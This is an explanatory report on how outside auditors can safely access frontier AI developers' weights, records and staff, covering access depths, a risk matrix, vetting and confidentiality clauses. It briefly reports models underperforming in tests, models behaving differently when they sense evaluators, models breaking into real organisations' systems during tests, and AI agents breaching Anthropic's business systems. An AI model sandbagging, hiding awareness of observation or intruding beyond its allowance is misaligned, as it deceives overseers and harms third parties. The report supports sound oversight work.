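# Secure auditor access to sensitive AI developer information: low-tech and high-tech pathways

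## What auditors ask to see and why developers hesitate

In an AI audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines an AI system and the company that built it. The auditor gathers evidence on whether the company's statements about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own published policy. The auditor can be a firm, a non-profit or a public body, but not a department of the developer. The companies discussed here develop the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

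An audit differs from a product review in the evidence behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit. The paper has 48 authors, several of whom work for organisations that carry out such assessments. It divides the work into verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a model, and evaluation, which means measuring something, such as how well the model writes code for breaking into computers. An audit needs both because a developer may make only weak claims, such as that it thought about safety before a launch, and verifying those is easy but of little use.

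Public information isn't enough for auditors. Developers use some models only inside the company, and they withhold details that criminals could exploit. A model's final answers may also reveal little about how it produced them, especially if the model performs below its real ability during a test. Even so, at the end of 2025 Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers.

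### The evidence

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them has the model. An auditor may want to work with the weights to study how the model arrives at its answers, or to train it a little further and see whether a dangerous skill comes back. Auditors may also need unreleased versions of the model. Developers train their products to refuse dangerous requests, and a "helpful-only" version, which has had little or none of that training, shows what the model could do if the refusals failed. Without such a version, an auditor cannot credibly say how high the risk could be. Access to training data can help an auditor check other claims, such as that the developer left out certain virology papers.

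Auditors also ask to see records. Logs show what a system did and when. Records of computing use show how the developer used its chips. If the declared training runs leave a large share of that use unaccounted for, an auditor has reason to ask about an undisclosed model. Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. Internal risk assessments give the staff's view before a release, which may be less reassuring than the published one. Board minutes, approval emails and decision logs help show whether the company follows its own rules. For example, a developer may have promised not to release a model until a safety committee approves it, and testing the model can't establish whether the committee met before or after the launch.

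Documents may not be enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people. Brundage and colleagues' list of sources also includes such access, through formal interviews with staff and executives as well as attendance at meetings and casual conversation. This makes secrets harder to protect, because a company can redact a document before handing it over but can't redact a conversation.

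No single audit needs all of this. Brundage and colleagues propose matching access to the risk that the developer's systems pose and to the confidence the audit is meant to provide, which they grade on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

For the model itself, auditors distinguish three depths of access.

With *black-box access*, the auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers, as a customer would, but cannot see the model's internal workings. The auditor can test a claim that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks by sending many requests for such help, disguised in different ways, and counting how often the model complies. Black-box access is not enough to test a claim that the model lacks the skill to help, because the auditor cannot tell from a poor answer whether the model could have done better.

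*Grey-box access* lets an auditor see part of a model's internal workings. The auditor might read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer, or see the logits, the numerical scores from which the model picks its next word. An auditor with the chain of thought can check a claim that the model's written reasoning contained no plan to mislead its users. It is harder to establish whether the model would have behaved the same way unobserved. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, that kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. When users appeared to work at AI companies, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person,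 but according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do so visibly. A chain of thought that shows no such recognition is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model behaved as it would have unobserved.

*White-box access* means seeing everything in the model: the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the signals passing through the network as it runs. Brundage and colleagues also include the training data. With this access and an inspection of the machines that serve the public, an auditor can check that the model being tested is identical to the one customers use. The auditor still cannot check that the developer has no other model, such as one in another data centre. Brundage and colleagues call this the "completeness problem" and treat it as one of the main obstacles to audits that could rule out deliberate deception.

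None of the three terms covers records or staff. An auditor could hold every weight and still not know when the safety committee met.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Developers have good reasons to hesitate. Weights are worth a great deal to a competitor or a hostile state, and the information that would prove a claim is often the information that most needs protection. Brundage and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off, a term they take from writing on arms control.

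If a developer says that its model weights are safe from theft, convincing evidence would include its network plan, the list of people who hold the keys and the results of the last simulated break-in. The developer may hesitate to share these documents because they would also help a thief.

In other cases, sensitive material is mixed in with the evidence the auditor needs. A report on a model that helped someone commit fraud may contain the user's private messages, the name of the bank and a description of the filter the user bypassed. The auditor may need only two lines of the report, and someone has to separate them from the rest without losing relevant evidence.

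Privacy rules restrict who may see some datasets, and export controls can bar foreign nationals from certain technical information, which is a problem for an audit team with members from several countries. Developers may also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

Developers may also hesitate for a less respectable reason, which is that a document is embarrassing. They can call it sensitive, and an outsider who has not seen it cannot tell whether it is. Critics raised this concern when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which opens with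 such a reservation has already lost the game on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected political and commercial motives to decide what gets redacted. Their worry has some force, since "proprietary" could cover most of what a company writes down.

As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, as established auditing standards already provide. They also want the two sides to have somewhere to take the dispute. The remedy helps outsiders only if the published report mentions the refusal.

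Companies routinely open their books to financial auditors and prospective buyers, and they pay penetration testers to break into their networks, all under agreed terms. These precedents for giving outsiders access are encouraging up to a point, but a copied model keeps working for whoever copied it, even after leaked accounts would have gone out of date.

### Low-tech and high-tech answers

Brundage and colleagues sort the ways of easing the trade-off into two pathways. The *low-tech pathway* adds the auditor to the people the developer already trusts with secrets, and relies on ordinary legal and physical measures to prevent leaks. The developer runs background checks, has the auditor sign a confidentiality agreement, and provides a monitored laptop or a clean room (an isolated workspace from which nothing may leave). It can also divide the material among several auditors so that none of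 them has all of it.

On the *high-tech pathway*, technology limits what the auditor can learn or take away, whatever the auditor intends. Some tools are cryptographic and can sometimes prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. Others are more general; for example, an AI system might read confidential files and produce a summary that leaves out the sensitive details.

Suppose a developer claims that it had fewer than ten serious incidents last year. To check this on the low-tech pathway, an auditor reads the incident reports in a locked room. On the high-tech pathway, a program whose code the auditor and the developer have both inspected processes the reports on protected hardware and releases a single number.

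The division between low-tech and high-tech methods is a simplification, and Brundage and colleagues concede in a footnote that they "gloss over many details". A monitored laptop is a piece of technology, and people design and manufacture the protected hardware. Real arrangements will usually mix the two. For now, the more useful distinction is how ready the methods are. Developers can use the low-tech methods today, but intensive vetting takes time and few people are suitable. Several of the high-tech methods must become much more efficient before they can handle the largest models.

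### Residual trust

Both pathways still require trust. *Residual trust* is what must be true of someone's conduct or competence, even with all the safeguards in place, for the secrets to stay safe or the finding to be sound. It can be identified in a given arrangement by asking what the auditor must refrain from doing, who would notice a breach, and who must be trusted in the auditor's place.

The auditor in the locked room has no phone, and a guard checks her notes at the door, but she can remember what she read. If she later describes the weak filter to a friend or her next client, quite possibly nobody will find out, or not in time. The developer is relying on her character and her fear of breaching the contract to keep her from telling anyone.

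With the program, the auditor never sees a report, so she can leak only a number that the developer had already agreed to release. But both sides now depend on the people who wrote and checked the program and on the hardware manufacturer. The auditor also depends on the employee who loaded the files. If that employee loaded only 40 of the 60 reports, the answer will be wrong even though the program counts correctly.

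An employee could just as easily leave 20 reports out of the locked room, but an auditor reading there might notice a gap in the numbering or a mention of an earlier incident that she has not read about. She could not notice this from a program that returns one number, unless its designers had anticipated the problem. An arrangement can therefore make a leak less likely but a false finding more likely, so residual trust has to cover whether the result is sound as well as whether the secrets are safe.

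### The auditor's own secrets

Auditors also need to protect their test questions from developers. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, and the next audit will then measure what the model has memorized. This could also happen by accident if test questions left in the developer's stored data end up in a later training set.

Auditors usually test a model through black-box access, which sends their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. Moving the model to the auditor's machines would hide the questions but expose the weights. To protect both, the two sides would need to run the test somewhere neither can look into.

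Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the auditor from taking protected material away and stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Failing that, they suggest that developers promise not to view, keep or train on the questions and answers without the auditor's explicit consent. The auditor can also hide distinctive pieces of data, called canaries, among the questions. If a later model can reproduce one, the developer has probably trained on the test. But the auditor learns of the training only afterwards, and a developer set on cheating could look for canaries and delete them. The promise still requires a good deal of trust, because the developer must refrain from reading logs on its own servers, where no outsider is likely to notice.

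In biosecurity, a good set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, along with the answer key, may itself be hazardous, so the auditor has to guard it from everyone, not only from the company being audited.

### Who now asks for audits

Most outside assessments so far have been voluntary for developers, under private contracts whose terms few people saw. In 2026 governments began to expect more, though in the United States these expectations had little legal force.

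The most prominent American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: the developer's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

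The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditor's task has become less clear. In September the auditor was to assess whether the company's controls work, which calls for records and interviews. The December statement refers to monitoring "model safety", which suggests continuing access to the models.

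Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is fair. It applies equally to access, because a company can hire an auditor by the end of December without having settled what the auditor will see.

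Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code provides for independent outside evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks, and for evaluators to have enough access to do the work. How much access is enough depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator with only a customer's access could count how often a model refuses requests, but couldn't find out what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

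California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the idea behind the law is that developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain powers to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. As passed, the California law requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire an auditor.

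## Listing the information and what could go wrong with it

Arranging access starts with an inventory. For each item the auditor asks for, the auditor and developer write down which claim it would test and what harm would follow if it were leaked or altered. An outsider who can change a model could plant a hidden flaw in it, and a developer who edits a log before handing it over can get a clean audit despite a bad record. People tend to forget alteration because most discussion of secrets is about leaks.

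An inventory also tends to reduce how much information the auditor requests. An auditor who has to state which claim she would check with "all incident reports" may find that she needs only dates, severity grades and a few full reports. The developer has to state what harm disclosing each item could cause, which is harder than calling everything sensitive.

The claims come from the purpose of the audit. The harms are harder to list, because few cases of an auditor's access going wrong are public. The most detailed public guide to these harms comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

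### The access-risk matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the taskforce's work as a grid, with types of access down the side and types of risk across the top. Most cells hold a rating of high, medium or low. The taskforce developed the grid over three online workshops between October and December 2025, and participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. In all, 39 experts contributed, from AI developers, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Google supported the project. The ratings cover only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only access by private evaluators and independent researchers, not by regulators or the police.

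The paper's summary refers to six types of access and its main text to seven, but the matrix has eight rows because training data and evaluation results are in separate rows.

| Type of access | What the auditor can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | Answers to prompts, sometimes with the model's reasoning or numerical scores | Jailbreak |
| Model internals (read) | Weights, activations and architecture | Model theft; accidental exposure |
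| Model internals (write) | The same internals, with the power to change them | Model manipulation; jailbreak; weaponisation; access persistence |
| Configuration | Settings and the standing instructions given to the model | None |
| Training data | Samples and descriptions of the data | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Tests, scores and known weaknesses | Accidental exposure |
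| Environment and scaffolding | Tools, network connections and login tokens around the model | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Servers, hardware and network details | Credential compromise; access persistence |

The taskforce names seven risks. *Model theft* means getting a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training a new model on many of the old one's answers. *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one. *Model manipulation* means changing the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Such a change lasts and affects every later user. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around the model's safety training, and its effect ends with the session.

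*Accidental exposure* is the release of information by mistake. *Credential compromise* is the theft of an auditor's login, and *access persistence* is a login that still works after the audit ends. The matrix has one more column, for weaponisation, which means someone using the model's abilities to cause real-world harm. Hurel and colleagues treat it as a possible result of the seven risks.

A rating is high if the access is a main route to the harm, so that the attack would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps noticeably but isn't a main route, and low if it contributes little or only indirectly. Read access to the weights rates high for model theft, because someone who can read the weights can steal the model by copying them. Asking the model questions rates medium, because a thief can use the answers to train a similar model (distillation).

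The ratings therefore describe how much a type of access contributes to a harm, but not how large the harm would be. Accidental exposure is rated high for both the weights and the evaluation results, although a developer can fix the weaknesses listed in a leaked test report but cannot recall a leaked model. Anyone who uses the matrix to fill in an inventory has to judge the size of the harm separately.

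Write access to model internals ranks as the most dangerous type. It has four high ratings, and no other type has more than two. An auditor needs it for any test that involves further training, but it would also let an attacker remove the safety training.

Every type of access carries risk, even querying the model. In 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated queries. According to Hurel and colleagues, the allegation was that DeepSeek abused OpenAI's ordinary API, without a break-in.

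Stolen logins and logins that still work after the audit ends make every other risk worse. A thief with an auditor's login can do whatever the auditor could, so the damage depends on what the login gives access to. Hurel and colleagues conclude that managing logins and revoking access are core safeguards for any kind of evaluation.

They also warn that seemingly harmless material can help an attacker. Evaluation results, for example, are less sensitive than training data but reveal where a model is weak.

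### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are expert judgement, which Hurel and colleagues call "merely indicative rather than conclusive". They also say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples don't necessarily come from outside evaluations. Participants had trouble telling existing threats from potential ones, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. An earlier matrix, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, was also based on closed working groups, along with a survey and interviews. Neither matrix is based on a count of incidents, so even if they agreed on every point, that would show only that experts share a view.

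The citations in the matrix's cells are supposed to show how strong the evidence is. The cells on stolen credentials and lingering access have no citations, although Hurel and colleagues say these two problems amplify all the others. Their claim is still plausible, because both problems are familiar from ordinary computer security. But the matrix doesn't show how often either has happened to an AI evaluator.

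The details are also inconsistent in places. The row for environment and scaffolding includes login tokens but has no rating for credential compromise, which the same paper elsewhere lists as a risk of that access. Hurel and colleagues name querying and evaluation results as the types with the lowest overall risk, but each has a high rating, while configuration has no high ratings. These look like mistakes in a first draft written by many people, and the taskforce describes the matrix as a living document. They are a reason to use the matrix as a checklist rather than add up its scores.

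Google's support and AI developers' participation in the workshops could make readers suspect that the ratings overstate the danger of access. But evaluators also took part, and the paper argues against blanket restrictions.

Two omissions matter more for an inventory. The matrix covers the model, its data and the machines it runs on, but has no row for staff interviews or company records such as board minutes. It also leaves out harm that a model causes by itself. Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaving models but deliberately concentrate on human attackers and human error.

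In July 2026, two months after Hurel and colleagues published, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which this happened. All six took place in the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluator that Hurel and colleagues name as an example of the field. An inventory should therefore also record what the model could reach from the auditor's machines, including whether it could reach the internet.

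### Dishonest auditors, hacked auditors and forgotten accounts

The matrix sorts risks by what happens to the model. The choice of safeguards also depends on how the access failed, because a safeguard against one kind of failure may do nothing about another. An auditor may be dishonest, an honest auditor may be careless or get hacked, or the developer may never switch the access off.

A dishonest auditor has a valid login and a good reason to open the files, so stronger passwords won't stop her. The relevant controls on the taskforce's list are personnel screening, contract terms that protect intellectual property, workspaces that block exports, and session logs that somebody reviews. The developer can also watch her queries for odd patterns, such as thousands of prompts that have little to do with the test but would be useful for distillation.

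The best-known leak by people with permitted access was of Meta's LLaMA, then one of the leading language models. Meta released it in February 2023 to researchers it had approved. Two US senators noted in a letter to the company that Meta had let the researchers download the model instead of keeping it under central control (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). Within days, a link to the full model appeared on the message board 4chan and spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The senators thought that Meta's vetting and safeguards had been minimal, according to the press release *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023).

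Hurel and colleagues class the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors. That describes Meta's part, but someone deliberately posted the link. Once researchers had the model on their own computers, Meta could not take it back, however good its security was.

Screening and contracts do little to protect information if a hacker controls an honest auditor's laptop. The taskforce's controls for this risk include a second proof of identity at login, physical security keys, security training, monitoring for unusual activity, and a check of the auditor's own security before access begins. The auditor should also be required to report any breach, since the developer may not be able to see it.

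Attackers have gone through trusted outsiders to reach companies' data. In August 2025, Google's threat intelligence staff reported that thieves had stolen login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. The tokens carried the access the companies had given Drift, and Hurel and colleagues recount that the thieves used them to take large volumes of those records.

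In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was testing under an Anthropic programme that allows outsiders to look for weaknesses, and the agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and personnel. Cathedral said they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

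Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's agents had accessed a limited set of systems but said they had not reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

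The two companies still disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

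The case matters for the inventory because auditors want meeting transcripts and internal messages as evidence. At Anthropic, these were in ordinary business software, with less protection than the weights. No auditor was involved, so the case doesn't show how often auditors leak information. But if an auditor copies such records into her own firm's email or file storage, they can be stolen from there too. The inventory should list where each item is now, where the auditor will keep it and which suppliers' software it passes through.

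A more mundane risk is that an auditor's login keeps working after the audit ends, and someone could find it a year later. The taskforce recommends logins that expire automatically, end-of-audit checklists and regular searches for dormant accounts. Much of this falls to the developer, because an auditor who has moved on may not know she still has access.

Documented cases of this failure are scarce. Hurel and colleagues cite a July 2025 Business Insider report that a contractor for Anthropic had left a folder of instructions for training its AI open to anyone. This was a misconfiguration, as they concede, so it is an example of carelessness more than of a forgotten account. They also concede that nobody is known to have misused the folder.

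The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview is a closer match, though it involved all three failures to some degree. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Members of a private chat group gained access the same day, apparently by guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's other addresses. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach to a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of an outside supplier.

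*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor and that the group also used information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group was still using the model two weeks after the launch, when Bloomberg broke the story. Regularly comparing the people using the model with those who were supposed to have access might have ended the group's access sooner. An expiry date would not have kept its members out on the first day.

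The taskforce's full list divides controls into technical, procedural and contractual, and assigns each to the developer or to both sides jointly. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, such as running the model inside a secure enclave (a protected area of a processor), and most of the others are joint. The list has no entry for model manipulation, the risk most closely tied to write access. Confining any further training to an isolated copy of the model, which the list includes as a control against jailbreaks, would also help with this risk. The developer could delete the copy after the test, so that no change reaches customers.

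### A worked inventory

Suppose a developer has made five claims about a newly released model, and an auditor has asked for one item to test each claim. An inventory could look like this.

| Item | Claim it would test | Harm if it leaked | Harm if someone altered it | Least the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model the auditor tested is the one customers use | Anyone could run the model indefinitely, without the developer's safeguards | A backdoor could reach customers, or the finding could concern the wrong model | A comparison of the two files on the developer's machines |
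| Unreleased version without refusal training | The model could give little help with making a pathogen even if its refusals failed | Outsiders could get answers that the public model refuses to give | A weakened version would make the risk look smaller | Prompts and answers, through a login that expires after the test |
| Training-data samples | The developer left out certain virology papers | Rivals could learn how the developer chooses data, and private text could get out | A hand-picked sample would hide the papers | A search of the whole dataset for those papers |
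| Incident log | There were fewer than ten serious incidents last year | Users' private messages and working ways around the filters could get out | Missing or downgraded entries would lower the count | Dates, grades and summaries, with some full reports that the auditor picks |
| Board minutes | The safety committee approved the model before its release | Business plans and legal advice could get out | A backdated entry would hide a late approval | The entry for that decision, and an independent record of the release date |

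The auditor needs only read access to the weights to test the claim, so the developer can refuse write access without weakening the test. Refusing it removes the worst row of the matrix. If the auditor also wants to retrain the model, that belongs on a separate line with its own claim and safeguards.

The rows of Hurel and colleagues' matrix don't distinguish between a public model and the unreleased version, which answers dangerous questions freely. In both cases the auditor only sends prompts and reads answers, which they count among the least risky types of access. But a thief with the login to the unreleased version could do harm without the weights, as the Mythos case suggests. The developer should therefore protect this login much more carefully than an ordinary customer's.

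Writing down the claim about the training data shows that the auditor was wrong to ask for a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the documents are forbidden papers, a random sample of *n* documents misses all of them with probability about (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 such papers among 100 million documents, a sample of 100,000 would miss every one about 90% of the time. The auditor would see a lot of confidential data and learn almost nothing about the claim. Searching the whole dataset for the papers' titles and distinctive passages would test the claim far better and reveal less. It could still miss reworded copies, and the auditor would need some assurance that the developer had searched the real dataset.

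The incident log has no row in the matrix. The closest row is evaluation results, since both describe known weaknesses. Some of the harm from a leak would fade with time, because a description of how to bypass a filter is of little use once the developer has fixed the filter. Users' private messages remain sensitive, so the developer should remove names and message text before sharing the log. The auditor should choose which reports to read in full and include some that the developer graded as minor. Otherwise the developer could keep the count of serious incidents below ten by grading them leniently.

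Board minutes would do little to help someone copy the model, and the matrix has no category for them, but they could embarrass the company or help its opponent in a lawsuit. They are also easy to rewrite, so the auditor should compare the approval date with a record that the committee does not control, such as the automatic log of the model's release. She can read the entry on the developer's premises and write down only the date, so there is no copy in her email for a hacker to find.

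## Vetting auditors and binding them by contract

Once the developer and the auditor agree on what the auditor needs to see, the developer has to decide which people may see it and what they must promise. It can check their backgrounds, restrict who else they work for, give each of them only part of the material and have them sign a contract. Stricter low-tech arrangements, such as locked rooms, can't stop an auditor from remembering what she read, so they depend on these safeguards too.

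### Choosing the people

A background check confirms a person's identity and work history. It can also reveal things that would make them easy to bribe or blackmail, such as large debts or hidden ties to a foreign government. Most people who fail such a check will probably be honest. Suppose 2 in 1,000 qualified auditors would sell a secret, and a check catches four in five of them but wrongly rejects 5% of honest candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, the developer would turn away about 50 honest people and, on average, fewer than two who would have sold a secret. Rejecting that many honest candidates is a serious loss because the field has few experts.

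A developer with a veto over individual auditors can also keep out its critics. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, sets out the terms on which the research lab's staff would work inside OpenAI for six weeks. Under those terms, OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, but a company may see a conflict of interest in anyone who has criticised it. It could allay suspicion that it is excluding critics by giving written reasons for each refusal, or by leaving the checks to a firm that both sides accept.

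An auditor who owns shares in the developer or hopes for a job there may soften her findings, and the developer's secrets may reach a rival through an auditor who has ties to it. Auditors should therefore disclose their investments, fees, grants, past employers and current job offers. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory.

The OpenAI programme includes a case where disclosure would help. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would assess its models from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role in the programme looks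 a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Readers of Goodfire's findings would want to know that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company, though none of this makes the findings wrong. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

A cooling-off period is a wait between two jobs that would otherwise create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want one for people moving from a developer to an auditor and for people moving the other way. Someone who has just left a developer might end up auditing their own work, and an auditor who expects to join the developer soon has a reason to please it. OpenAI's protocols for the four assessors include both conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

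It isn't obvious how long an auditor should have to wait before working for a rival. A year may be enough for a list of unfixed security flaws to lose its value, but a good method for selecting training data could stay useful for longer. A developer may also be unable to enforce an individual auditor's promise not to join a rival, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job after they leave an employer. The developer would probably find it easier to enforce a promise by the auditing organisation to keep that auditor off rivals' projects while she works for the organisation.

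AI companies and evaluators have discussed a stricter rule that would ban evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). If the ban covers only individuals, an evaluator with enough staff can send a different team to each company. If it covers whole organisations, the six companies that signed the White House accord would need six separate auditors for work of this kind. Each auditor would then have a single large client, and would find it hard to criticise that client if it could not afford to lose the business.

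### Dividing the material

A developer can also split sensitive material so that no single auditor sees all of it. One might see how the developer chose its training data, another the model's design, and a third the training settings. A rival would need all three to copy the method.

Splitting material among several auditors makes it less likely that everything leaks, but more likely that something does. Suppose each auditor has a 2% chance of leaking whatever she holds, independently of the others. If one auditor holds everything, there is a 2% chance that it all leaks. If three auditors hold a third each, that chance falls to 0.02³, or 8 in a million, but the chance that at least one of them leaks her share is 1 − 0.98³, or almost 6%. The expected share of the material that leaks is 2% either way.

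Dividing sensitive information among auditors is worthwhile when the pieces are worth much less apart than together, as with a training method. It doesn't protect users' private messages, because each leaked message does harm on its own. It also works poorly for model weights, because an auditor who needs to study the whole model can't do much with a third of it.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because three colleagues talk to each other. If they all keep their notes on the same server, a single hacker can take all three pieces. The pieces need to be stored separately, and ideally the three people would work for different employers.

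Dividing information among auditors can also hide contradictions. Two auditors who each see only one document might never notice that the incident log mentions a model missing from the computing records. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some material with only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. A lead auditor could read both documents there and look for contradictions. This would leave no second copy to steal, though the developer would still have to trust one person with all the information.

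### A confidentiality agreement, clause by clause

Before an auditor reads, say, a developer's incident log, her organisation signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which has to define what counts as confidential. Developers tend to want the definition to cover everything the auditor sees. NDAs normally exclude information that is already public, that the recipient already knew, or that she later works out independently or obtains lawfully elsewhere. Some technology companies also accept a "residuals" clause, which lets people use whatever they happen to remember. An AI developer has good reason to refuse one, because information leaves a supervised room mainly in people's memories. But the agreement should leave the auditor free to use the general skills she picks up, since she can't unlearn them.

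The *permitted use* clause lets the auditor use the information only for the audit. She may use the log to check the number of serious incidents, but not to write a research paper or advise another client. The clause should name the people she may discuss it with, including the developer's own safety committee. Otherwise a manager could tell her that taking her concerns to the board would breach the contract.

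*Storage and destruction* covers where the auditor keeps the material, who can open it and when she must delete it. It should specify whether she may paste extracts into an AI assistant, since that could send them to another developer's servers. But she will need the evidence if somebody challenges her finding two years after she deletes it. In the United States, auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years. An auditor of an AI developer could leave a sealed copy with the developer or a neutral custodian and keep only a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later change to the copy.

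Under a *breach notice* clause, the auditor must tell the developer quickly, perhaps within a day or two, if she loses material or suspects that someone has taken it. The developer can then replace passwords or fix an exposed weakness, though the clause doesn't help if nobody notices the theft. The contract also needs to reward prompt reporting, for example with lower liability. Otherwise, an auditor who expects ruinous penalties even if she reports promptly may keep quiet and hope nobody finds out.

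*Liability* terms set who pays for the loss if there is a breach. A developer would like the auditor to bear all of it, but a small organisation can't responsibly accept a risk many times its annual budget. The usual compromise is a cap, which may not apply to deliberate breaches. The developer can also ask a court to order someone to stop disclosing a secret, which helps if the secret has reached only one person but not if it is already on a public website.

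The *duration* of the confidentiality duty should depend on the item in the inventory. The duty might last as long as the weights remain valuable, while for a report on how a user bypassed a filter, it might last only until the developer has fixed the filter. A single term for everything is either too short for the most valuable secrets or so long that the auditor can never describe what she learned, even after it has become harmless.

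The exceptions to an NDA need the most care, because without them the agreement can hide a danger to the public. NDAs normally allow disclosure under a court order. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, and much of what would alarm an AI auditor may be legal. For example, a developer that ignores its own published safety policy hasn't necessarily broken a law. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only the developer's own safety staff, not an outside auditor's employees.

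An auditor should therefore ask for a plainly worded exception, which could let her report a serious danger to named public bodies without getting the developer's permission or warning it first. The developer can reasonably insist that she send only what the report requires, through a secure channel.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough

All of these duties take effect after a leak. The developer has to notice the leak, trace it to the auditor, prove it in court and then collect the money, so the contract works mainly by making the auditor expect to lose more from leaking than she would gain.

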